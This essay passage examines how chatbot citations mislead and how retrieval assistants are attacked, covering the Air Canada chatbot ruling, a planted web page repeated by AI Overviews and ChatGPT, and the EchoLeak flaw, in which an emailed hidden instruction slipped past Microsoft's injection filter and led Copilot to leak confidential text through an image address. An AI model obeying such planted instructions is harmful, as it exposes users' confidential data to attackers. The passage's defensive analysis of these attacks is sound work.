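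After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused it.

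In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link in its chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another.

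The Air Canada case is weak evidence about RAG, although it is often described as an example of a language model's hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT was released. The case does bear on whether an operator can use citations to shift responsibility to the reader, because Air Canada supplied a correct link and still had to pay. A verifier that compared the reply with the linked page should have caught the contradiction before Moffatt read it.

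### Planted text in live assistants

Early in 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He had invented the ranking and the championship it was based on. Within about a day, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim when people asked about the subject. Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that self-published posts can manipulate the summaries.

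The attack was easy because nobody else had written about the topic. The planted page needed no special wording to come first in the search results. No other passage contradicted it, so voting among passages would not have helped, and the models' training had not covered the ranking. A record of the page's origin would have shown that the only source for the ranking was the winner's own website.

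One harmless stunt can't show how often planted text succeeds, but many serious topics have almost as little online coverage as the one it used. A small letting agency, for example, could write the only web page about its own complaints record. Assistants also draw on sites where anyone can post, which gives attackers another opening. The Decoder reports that among the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth.

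In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked assistants, in French, for news from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată*. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries and links, Gemini refused some of the requests, and Meta AI refused them all. Because the researchers asked for these outlets by name, the test doesn't show that the assistants would choose them unprompted. It does show that assistants can leave out important information about a source, since some found pages that mentioned the sanctions but did not always include the warning in their answers.

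### EchoLeak

A hidden instruction can do harm without making any answer false. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were worded as if they were for the employee, which helped the email get past Microsoft's filter for injected commands. The employee didn't need to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever could return the email along with confidential documents. The instructions then led the model to put some of the confidential text into a web address in its reply. The employee's software automatically loaded that address as an image, which sent the text to the attacker.

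Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak has no known victims, but researchers showed that it worked on a widely used product that already had a filter against such attacks. Citation verification might not have caught the leak, because every factual sentence in Copilot's reply could have had a sound citation. Limits on what the system can do would have stopped it. For example, an operator can keep outsiders' emails apart from confidential files during retrieval and stop replies from loading external addresses.

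### Whether readers open the citations

Citations protect readers only if some of them look at the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they click, and someone who sometimes clicks will not check every answer. Even so, the share of respondents using chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

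Many people trust the answers without checking. In BBC research that the EBU report cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and almost half of those under 35 did. A survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found that people's trust in an AI answer also depended on the news brands it cited. A reader who judges by the brand cannot tell when the cited article doesn't support the claim. Errors can also harm the publisher, since 42% of adults in the BBC research said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary contained errors.

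In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with relevant citations, random ones or none. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but participants who checked them trusted the answers less. Checking may not have caused the whole drop, since people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The effect of random citations doesn't have this problem, and it means that an operator can make a chatbot more trusted without making its answers any better supported. Liu, Zhang and Liang had similarly found that, among search engines, the answers raters considered more useful tended to have weaker citations.

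Experts can check more effectively, but they don't always read the full source. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of American and Dutch doctors, some said they used the references to judge whether an answer was reliable, and that this gave them a sense of security. One preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources. Recognising a reputable source is quicker than confirming that it supports the claim, and the legal audit shows how often a real, authoritative source can accompany a false statement.

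Suppose the tenant's chatbot gives a wrong deadline with a link beside it. If a quarter of tenants open the link and half of those notice the mismatch (the second figure is a guess), seven out of eight would leave with the wrong date, and many of them would trust it more because of the link.
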